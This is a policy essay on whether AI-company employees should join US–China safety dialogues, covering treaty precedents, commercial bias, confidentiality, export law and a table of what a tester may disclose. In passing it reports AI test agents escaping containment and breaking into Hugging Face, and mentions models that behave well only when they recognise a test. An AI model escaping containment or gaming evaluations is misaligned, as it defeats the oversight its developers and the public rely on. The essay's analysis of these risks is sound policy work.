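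The group might then overcorrect and ask for a notice whenever monitoring raises an alarm, which would produce more notices than any foreign ministry could handle. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, but the full search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

It would still be hard to decide whether some cases count as incidents. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It is unclear whether that is an incident if nobody is known to have exploited the gap. An employee could explain how hard such gaps are to find, but would have no special authority on the political question of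 whether the other government should hear about them.

Every fact in this example is public, so a well-read academic could have made most of the corrections. But the academic could not compare the new draft with a year of unpublished incidents to see whether it would produce two notices or two hundred. An employee might be able to, though her duty of confidentiality would probably forbid her to give the number. She could perhaps say that the wording seemed too broad, but she could not describe undisclosed incidents, weaknesses her colleagues had yet to fix, or what the next model can do. She also could not promise that her company would report anything.

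### The chemical industry and the ban on chemical weapons

Diplomats negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva in the 1980s faced a comparable problem. Many of the substances they wanted to control had civilian uses. Thiodiglycol can be converted into mustard gas in one step, and manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. To make a ban verifiable, countries would have to let inspectors into civilian factories.

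Chemical companies knew who made the substances that could be used in chemical weapons, in what quantities and for what purpose, which helped negotiators set thresholds that would not cover every small user. Companies also opened working plants for trial inspections, which showed what inspectors needed to see and where trade secrets were at risk. In 1989, government and industry representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra, and the industry publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

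The companies wanted to protect their secrets and keep inspections bearable, and the treaty that opened for signature in 1993 reflects both aims. It has an annex on confidentiality, and during a short-notice inspection, staff at a site may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers as long as they make a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns by other means. Industry advised on these provisions, but governments negotiated and decided the final text. The companies also had a commercial motive for supporting the treaty, because it restricts trade with countries that don't join. In the 1990s, the American industry association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify.

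The chemical weapons talks were an official negotiation that produced a binding treaty, so they resemble an unofficial dialogue only in part. The Canberra conference comes closest, although governments sent official delegations. The companies' interests also differ. Hardly any chemical company earned money from nerve gas, so a ban brought the industry paperwork and inspections but did not take away an important product. In AI, customers often pay for the same abilities that worry governments, such as finding security holes, which a model can do for a bank or for a thief.

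Organisers could most easily copy the trial inspections. Companies from both countries could test a draft notification rule on an invented incident and report where the rule failed, without revealing any real incidents.

### Industry experts on the ozone panels

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and required governments to review those limits regularly with the help of expert panels. The technical panel, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has committees for different uses of the chemicals. Engineers from industry have served on these committees from the start, alongside officials and academics.

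They told governments things that were hard to find out elsewhere, mainly whether a substitute worked and how soon factories could switch. For example, specialists on the committee for halons, a family of gases used to put out fires, knew that a large share of the gas escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Users could therefore cut emissions quickly without leaving buildings unprotected. In 1992 governments agreed that developed countries would stop producing halons by the start of 1994, two years before the main refrigerant gases.

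Panel members serve in a personal capacity, whoever nominated them, and must declare their interests. Committees include people from firms that sell substitutes, which gain from strict limits, as well as people from firms that depend on the old chemical and gain from loose ones. The panel sets out options, and governments choose among them. This system worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide. Experts argued for years over how good the alternatives were, and some farmers kept their exemptions long after the general deadline of 2005.

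Participants in unofficial dialogues speak in a personal capacity, as members of the ozone panels do, so in this respect the panels are a closer match than the chemical weapons talks. But the panels belong to a treaty, and governments send them questions, expect written reports and have already agreed on the goal. Until recently, no US–China dialogue on AI had anything like that. The planned incident channel is a start, because it raises the kind of technical question the ozone panels were good at answering, namely what should trigger an alert.

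## How do commercial interests affect what company staff say?

Company staff have an interest in how an AI safety dialogue turns out, just as industry engineers had an interest in the work of the ozone panels. A new testing rule may cost their employer money or hurt a competitor. Many also own shares in their company, so even a researcher who never thinks about sales can lose money from a rule she helps to draft. This can affect what she says even if she is honest, because some proposals may seem more sensible to her than others. The other participants will have trouble telling whether her view comes from experience or self-interest.

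### Rules that suit large companies

Safety rules often impose fixed costs. A team that tests every model before release costs a small developer about as much as a large one, so it takes up a larger share of the small developer's budget. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI argued for extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace of development. Roytburg thought a few well-funded companies could most easily manage these. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, went further in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), saying the top companies were building a "moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

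The incentive exists, but neither Roytburg nor Rolfes had evidence that it explains the companies' proposals. The best-documented case suggests a different bias. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought the company had put its business interests first. Anthropic said it would revise the text.

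There is better evidence of companies seeking light rules for themselves than heavy rules for others. In a dialogue, an employee might support testing in general but oppose a clause that lets a government stop a release.

### Which dangers get discussed

Employees could also steer a meeting towards dangers that don't embarrass their company. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that public talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons, and is more comfortable for Silicon Valley. She did not describe anyone steering a closed meeting, so it is still a suspicion that this happens in dialogues.

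The companies have published accounts of some of their own failures, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but this is only weak evidence of candour. OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

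An employee can also illustrate a danger with a competitor's failure. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei warned that agents like those that escaped OpenAI's tests might hijack computers across the internet within six to twelve months. The example was good, but Anthropic had break-ins of its own that he could have used.

Steering by company staff is not always harmful. In the dialogues on military AI, a company engineer would probably shift the conversation from weapons to testing, which is what Xu and Sun wanted.

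### Chip controls and open models

AI companies openly use safety arguments in debates about trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers, some of whom compete with Anthropic. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. People with no stake in Anthropic make the same argument, but it also serves the company's commercial interests.

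Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices, and he writes that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. On that view, whatever keeps Anthropic ahead also helps safety, so commercial and safety motives are nearly impossible to separate.

The argument over open models is similar. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, while many Chinese companies release their models' weights for anyone to download. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic had not signed a summer 2026 open letter on open-weight models. In a statement three days later, the company warned that such models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never called for a ban on them.

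Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. According to Roytburg, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using those models against OpenAI's agents. The team used an open Chinese model instead. His account is useful evidence about a real emergency, but his company hosts open models. A Moonshot AI employee who argued that openness makes everyone safer would have a similar interest.

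### Prestige and market intelligence

According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI used the public alarm of September 2026 to present themselves as cautious market leaders shortly before they hoped to sell shares to the public. A company might also send someone to a dialogue to look responsible, but closed meetings bring little publicity, and signing a public statement would do more for its image. The companies that went to Geneva in 2023 would not comment on the talks.

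Market intelligence is a more plausible benefit. The Chatham House Rule doesn't stop an employee from using what she hears commercially, and some safety questions also have commercial value. When Concordia AI visited OpenAI, the American researchers wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down. The answer matters both for safety and for planning OpenAI's next product. There is no public case of an employee using a dialogue for commercial intelligence, though confidentiality would make one hard to discover.

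### The dispute over a slowdown

Many of these suspicions surfaced in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned early that month and publicly called for a pause in AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He did not want a pause, but proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within hours.

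American critics asked what the companies had to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to the industry regulating itself. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that they thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

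Critics in China saw an attempt to keep America ahead. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay "self-serving editorializing" in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He thought its timing was convenient because Chinese models were catching up.

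Timing is weak evidence here because either the narrowing gap or the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier could have prompted Amodei to write when he did. Anthropic had also warned in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

The rest of the Chinese objection is stronger and doesn't depend on hidden motives. If both countries slow down while only one can freely buy the best chips, the country that is ahead will probably stay ahead. Amodei openly wanted this, writing that the United States should slow China's progress. He and his Chinese critics disagree about whether an American lead makes the world safer, and no Chinese participant in a dialogue is likely to concede that it does.

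The companies replied to the American criticism. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That answers the charge of opportunism, but Anthropic could still want rules on its own terms. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had just paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. However, OpenAI paused after one of its agents got past its containment, so it may have had little choice. In November, Amodei added that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission.

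Despite Chinese rejection of the slowdown, Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, according to Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy at DGA. A researcher from an American company could have a productive conversation with them about any of these risks, but it would go worse if she began with her chief executive's plan.

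### Disputes between the companies

Some participants may also work for companies in open conflict. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies more than half owned by organisations from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the state, which is a national security concern, and that they could use its models to improve their own models, which is at least partly a commercial one. The ban also cost Anthropic sales, which gives some support to Amodei's claim about lost revenue.

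In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges, and it attributed about 3.4 million of those to Moonshot. Outsiders cannot check these figures without Anthropic's records. The US government has since accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, ABC News reports, and China has replied that the United States is suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

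At a small meeting, a researcher from Moonshot might ask one from Anthropic how her company detects users who split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. This is a sensible safety question, since terrorists could use that trick. But similar monitoring also catches distillation, so the Anthropic researcher may refuse to answer, and the Moonshot researcher may feel that she has treated him as a thief. He also can't buy access to Claude to test what she says about it, although she can download Moonshot's open models and test his claims.

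The organisers could forbid any mention of distillation, but that would exclude a real safety question. Anthropic argues that copied models may lack the safeguards of the originals. If that is true, the participants ought to discuss it, although Anthropic would also want them to.

Some ordinary employees also distrust rival companies. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He was speaking for himself, but views like his could make a meeting with Anthropic staff hard to chair. No public report describes a dialogue breaking down over these disputes, perhaps because staff of the companies concerned have so rarely met.

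### For whom does a Western employee speak?

Few employees can bind their company, but listeners will still guess how closely an employee's words reflect company policy. That guess should depend on whether the speaker is a researcher, a policy specialist or an executive.

Researchers often speak freely, even in public. When Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that this was correct. According to Trent, Hubinger put his own estimate above 10 percent within ten years. That is a personal estimate, not an Anthropic forecast. But a researcher's alarm doesn't prove independence from the company, because critics such as Trent regard talk of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing. Researchers are more convincing when they say things their employer would dislike.

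Policy staff present their company's position as part of their job. The headline of Capelouto's *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (2026) identifies Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, by her company role, and most listeners at a dialogue would also see her as a company executive. Policy specialists may sincerely offer personal views, but they probably helped write the official ones. They are good people to ask what their company might accept, but a less obvious source of candid criticism of it.

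Executives can change company policy, so even a vague remark from one may sound like an offer. Amodei publishes his essays on his own website, but he can't easily stop people from reading them as Anthropic's plans.

### How far employees differ from their employers

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from July 2026, gives some evidence of what employees think. In it, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026), and later passed 1,300.

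A copy of the first-day list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Sam Bowman, who signed two of the IDAIS statements, is also on the list.

Senior company figures signed the letter, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes company statements from Anthropic and OpenAI supporting the effort. Given this support, it is a little surprising that almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, including some from both companies. They may have feared the public's reaction more than their employer's.

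The signatures also don't show what most employees think. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The others may have disagreed, not cared or not seen the letter.

The signatories' comments show more disagreement than the letter does. Mowshowitz thought its drafters had kept it ambiguous so that people with different views could sign. One Anthropic employee did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while a manager at the same company saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but a Google engineer wanted to work with China, noting that it had shown a desire to collaborate. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally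 coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI officially said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Another OpenAI signatory mentioned antitrust law, which could be a problem for a joint slowdown.

A few people criticised their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google said under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. A dialogue would benefit from remarks like this.

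Coxon's name is also on the first-day list. He and Amodei signed the same text in July, but in September he resigned and called for a pause that Amodei opposes. An organiser relying on the signatures would have expected them to say much the same thing at a dialogue.

### When listeners mistake a view for a promise

The website of *Pacing the Frontier* carries a notice that the comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. Such notices work less well in a conversation, particularly after somebody has translated and summarised it for officials in another country. Suppose an OpenAI researcher says at a dialogue that she would support stopping a training run if a Chinese company did the same. A Chinese professor then reports to a ministry that OpenAI is open to a mutual halt. Six months later, OpenAI starts its largest training run so far. The researcher has broken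 no promise, but the professor looks foolish to the officials who relied on him. They will probably discount what he reports from the next meeting, even if it is accurate.

Even a chief executive's published views can mislead in this way. After Amodei's September essay, a reader in Beijing might have expected Anthropic to ask Congress for limits on the pace of AI development. The draft bill that leaked in October did not include everything the company wanted. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei outlined legislation on pacing only in November. Companies normally develop policy this way, but a reader who had taken the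 essay as a commitment could easily have concluded in October that Anthropic had gone back on it.

Staff can also do damage by making the opposite mistake and presenting their company's position as a personal opinion. If a policy specialist does this, other participants may trust what she says as they would an independent expert's view. When the same sentences later appear in a company press release, those participants will wonder what else she was asked to say. Declaring her interests at the start would help, but she would also have to say during the discussion which of her opinions her employer shares.

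## What can company staff say without breaking confidentiality or export rules?

An employee who says she speaks only for herself still owes her employer confidentiality, and several laws limit what she may tell a foreign expert. The Chatham House Rule does not remove these duties, and courts and regulators have no obligation to respect it. It protects only her identity and lets the other participants use what they hear, which is what worries employers and export officials.

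Even if a company permits an employee to share its secrets, doing so may still break securities law, export controls or Chinese secrecy law, which the company can't waive.

### Employment contracts and trade secrets

AI companies normally require staff to keep unpublished information from work confidential, even after they leave. An employee who says she worries about biological misuse is giving an opinion, but if she adds that a model finished training last week and alarmed her colleagues, she is disclosing confidential information, even if she calls it a personal view.

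American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. An unpublished training method can qualify, and so can the knowledge that a promising method failed, because it saves a rival from trying that method. If an employee explains either to twenty people who have not promised secrecy, her company may lose the legal protection.

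Passing on a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied confidential files on the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. A careless answer at a seminar is far less serious, but a company lawyer who remembers the case will probably ask who else is attending.

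Whistleblower laws give staff little protection for what they say in these dialogues. Federal law protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, and California protects staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but neither protection covers disclosures to Chinese participants.

US investigations of safety incidents may make lawyers even more cautious. Suppose an employee at a dialogue describes a break-in and gets the time of the first alarm wrong. Investigators could later compare her version with the company's formal one, and they could question the other participants, since the Chatham House Rule creates no legal privilege. A careful lawyer would tell her to repeat only what is in the published report. This caution is unfortunate because the planned incident channel still lacks details.

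### Inside information

Staff at publicly traded AI companies may know things that would move their employer's share price. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba have long been publicly traded. Zhipu AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic went public in November 2026.

In the United States, information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Employees may not trade on such information before it is public, or tip off others for personal benefit. An employee who mentions a failed safety test out of concern about the risks probably gains nothing by it, and so does not commit insider trading. But a listener might trade on the information, in which case the employee would have to explain the disclosure, and most companies forbid such disclosures anyway.

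Safety news can easily be material to investors. If Anthropic suspended training, as OpenAI did in September, an employee who mentioned it over dinner before the announcement would be disclosing information investors would pay for.

Companies listed in Hong Kong must publish inside information promptly, with some exceptions that last only while the information stays secret. If a Zhipu employee shared inside information with a dozen academics and it leaked, the company might therefore have to announce it to the whole market. These companies already announce fairly dry regulatory matters. On 23 October, MiniMax told the exchange that it had registered some of its models under new Chinese export rules, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

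### When a conversation is an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of "technology" as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. The regulations expressly include spoken communication, so an engineer can export technology by answering a question.

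Moving the meeting to California doesn't avoid the export rules. Sharing technical information covered by those rules with a Chinese citizen is an ordinary export in Geneva and a "deemed export" in San Francisco. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats a deemed export as a shipment to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

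Published information falls outside the export regulations. Information counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a website, a library or a conference open to anyone interested. An employee may therefore read her company's published system cards aloud to any audience. However, saying something new in a closed meeting does not publish it, because the public can't attend.

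Whether unpublished information needs an export licence depends on what it concerns, where it is going and who will receive it. The controls are strict for advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. They have no standing category for AI model weights, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created one. An unpublished tip on organising a safety test will therefore often need no licence if the listener is an ordinary Chinese professor.

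Some safety topics fall under older export controls. The Commerce Department restricts technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and for developing software that breaks into computers, although it exempts exchanges needed to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to make a controlled item. On that theory, an employee who reads out a model's detailed instructions for growing a pathogen could be exporting them, even if she says nothing about how the model works.

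The government can also change the rules for a single company at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

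Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Commerce had previously treated remote use of software as a service, and a person who types a question into a model never sees its weights or code. But the department used a type of letter that it can send confidentially to a single firm. An employee might therefore be under a restriction that the organisers of a dialogue cannot find out about.

### When someone from a firm on the Entity List attends

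The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence, but it does not ban contact with them. An American employee may meet someone from a listed organisation, discuss published papers with them and listen to anything they say.

She has to be more careful with unpublished technical information. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes typical terms from a November 2026 rule, under which exporters need a licence "for all items subject to the EAR" (the export regulations) and officials presume they should refuse it. "All items" includes ordinary know-how that needs no licence for other Chinese recipients. Commerce put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025 on similarly broad terms, so the unpublished tip that she could give a professor might be illegal to give to a Zhipu researcher.

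A note that the Zhipu researcher attends in a personal capacity is unlikely to help, since he will take what he learns back to work. Sending him out of the room would not fully solve the problem either, because unpublished technology stays under the US regulations after it leaves the country. A professor who passed it on to Zhipu the next day could also need a licence. Some people also work for both a company and a university. Tang Jie, who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, was Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor.

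Organisers would still face this problem if they excluded companies, because the US Commerce Department's Entity List also includes research institutes. The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, and people from the academy took part in the first Singapore meeting a month later.

Technical standards offer a useful precedent. After the Commerce Department listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers held back at standards meetings because they didn't know whether speaking there required a licence. Commerce later allowed companies to share certain less sensitive technology with listed firms for work on standards that the participants intend to publish. A dialogue drafting a public standard for model testing might be able to use this permission, but most dialogues have no such aim. A company would also want its lawyers' opinion first.

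The list also changes quickly:

- An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June.
- The seven companies that Commerce added in November include an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Listing a subsidiary does not put its parent on the list.
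- Under a rule from September 2025, subsidiaries that listed firms own by half or more would face the same restrictions. It is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

A guest list checked in October could present a different legal problem by January, so it would be wise for the organiser to check it again in the week of the meeting.

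### Chinese secrecy law and the draft export controls

Chinese employees face the same kinds of restrictions, but with vaguer boundaries. China defines a trade secret much as the US does, but its criminal law makes it a separate offence to illegally provide trade secrets to foreign organisations or individuals. Prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government benefited.

China's state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Since 2023 its counter-espionage law has also protected documents and data "related to national security and interests", whether or not they are classified. An engineer may know exactly what her company considers confidential but still have to guess how an official would see a remark about, say, a model's hacking ability, so it is safest for her to say less.

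China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

The draft, as quoted by Token Runner, would restrict the technology of large models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models that rank in the world's top ten on public tests. It would also restrict the technology of systems that can run at least 60 agents at once and of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips. It would ban exports of large models trained on what China calls its "core data". According to Global Times, the ban would also cover agents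 that serve national defence or core government functions.

The commerce ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. Since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register before exporting anything on the proposed list, though registration is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

These controls could cover some conversations. The ministry's explanation deals with businesses. Under it, foreigners may keep using Chinese models through apps and websites, but installing a restricted model on a server abroad would count as an export. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. But China's general rules on technology exports also cover technical services, transfers of secret know-how and "other" forms of transfer, and a detailed tutorial could count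 as one of these.

The export controls probably don't cover ordinary safety talk, but they may cover step-by-step instruction. If a Moonshot AI engineer says that her company tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks, she hasn't transferred any technology. But if she explains how to keep a training run going on 15,000 chips when some of them fail, she may have exported a restricted technique, even if her listeners work on safety.

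Unreleased models would be a sensitive subject even without the catalogue. By July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Beijing has its own lists of foreign organisations, and some go further than the American one. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes measures that forbid people in China from "transactions, cooperation or other activities" with named organisations, including a non-governmental organisation. If a host were on such a list, Chinese guests could hardly accept the invitation, whatever they planned to say.

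### Two ways a dialogue can leak

A remark can be legal and still unwise. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, looked for subjects that Track II dialogues could discuss without giving away anything sensitive. They distinguished between two dangers.

Capability leakage, also called "proliferation", is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. Dual-use abilities, such as writing complex software, serve both civilian and military purposes. Sharing safety techniques can leak capability because many also make a model more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to do harm and better at following instructions. Teaching a rival this method would improve the rival's products and perhaps its weapons.

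Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing how capable a country's AI systems are against its government's wishes, even without explaining how they work. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing her company's work. A rival could then decide where to invest or which weaknesses to attack. It might also act more boldly if it learned that the other side's systems were less capable than it had feared. Guest and Williams point out that companies may have the same concern about their own employees attending.

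They were less sure that disclosure would make countries race harder to build powerful AI. In one formal model, more information about rivals increased the danger, but in a later one it did so only where a small lead was likely to decide the race. They therefore based their argument on national security.

Their sorting rule is fairly simple. A topic carries little risk of leakage if people can discuss it without unpublished technical details, and little risk of disclosure if they can discuss it without unpublished facts about what anyone's systems can do. They applied it to seven themes:

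| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from outside audits and risk assessments | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Which dangers regulators should tackle first, if unreleased models prompted the answer |
| International rules | Red lines, possible treaties and institutions | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
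| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Norms on what researchers should publish | How a company protects its model weights |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Published research and possible scenarios | New problems seen in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour; safe interaction between AI systems; stopping systems from seeking power | Methods that also make models more useful |
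| Tests for dangerous abilities | How to organise tests; tests for escaping human control | Tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons |

A participant can also disclose something without stating it. If she says her company has begun testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models now pose that danger. If a whole delegation keeps bringing up biological weapons, the other side may suspect its members have seen something alarming. Either inference could be wrong, and a wrong inference might be worse than an accurate leak.

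The last row of the table matters most for company staff, since many of them run such tests. Testers often use clever prompts or extra training to bring out a dangerous ability, because they want to know the worst a model could do. Instructions for testing whether a model can help make a weapon therefore partly explain how to get that help. Guest and Williams were less worried about tests of whether a model can evade human control, because they found it hard to imagine a country using that ability as a weapon against another.

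That was a reasonable view in 2024, but the Hugging Face break-in has weakened it by showing that skills for escape and attack overlap. Guest and Williams did warn that such tests could help people build better agents. An organiser using their table today should probably move the practical details of escape tests into the right-hand column.

They also didn't address how much leakage a safety gain is worth, a question company staff can't avoid. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. He would limit Track II to the less sensitive exchanges, and would shift to general approaches to testing if technical detail seemed too risky.

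Nobody can calculate such percentages before a meeting, but Sheehan's example shows he would accept a little leakage for a large gain in safety. His Carnegie colleague Singer was stricter about prompting methods and specialised biology, though he had official talks in mind. An employee at an unofficial meeting has no government to decide that an exception is worthwhile, so she should keep to Singer's limits at least as strictly.

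### Sorting statements about dangerous-capability tests

Suppose an American company sends a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. The other participants include Tsinghua professors and an employee of Zhipu AI. The table sorts ten things she might want to say.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our published policy requires a biological-weapons test before release." | Safe | Anyone can read the policy. |
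| "Give the model tools and many attempts, or you will underestimate it." | Safe | Evaluators have published this advice. |
| "Outside testers should be free to publish results that embarrass the company." | Safe | It is an opinion and contains no inside facts. |
| "We have a new way to tell when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. It works like this." | Needs clearance | It would help safety, but it may be a trade secret, and telling Zhipu may require a licence. |
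| "We doubled our biological testing team this autumn." | Needs clearance | Listeners may infer that the next model is more dangerous. |
| "One of our test agents reached the internet last month. We haven't published that." | Needs clearance | Other developers could learn from it, but it is confidential and investigators may take an interest. |
| "Failed tests have delayed our next model by two months." | Unsuitable until announced | It could move the share price, and rivals in the room raise a competition problem too. |
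| "These prompts got the model to give instructions it normally withholds." | Unsuitable | Anyone could use them to misuse the model. |
| "Our unreleased model can break into this power-grid software." | Unsuitable | It reveals an offensive ability and a target. |
| "Here is the model's full answer on growing the pathogen." | Unsuitable | The answer is dangerous in itself and may be controlled technology. |

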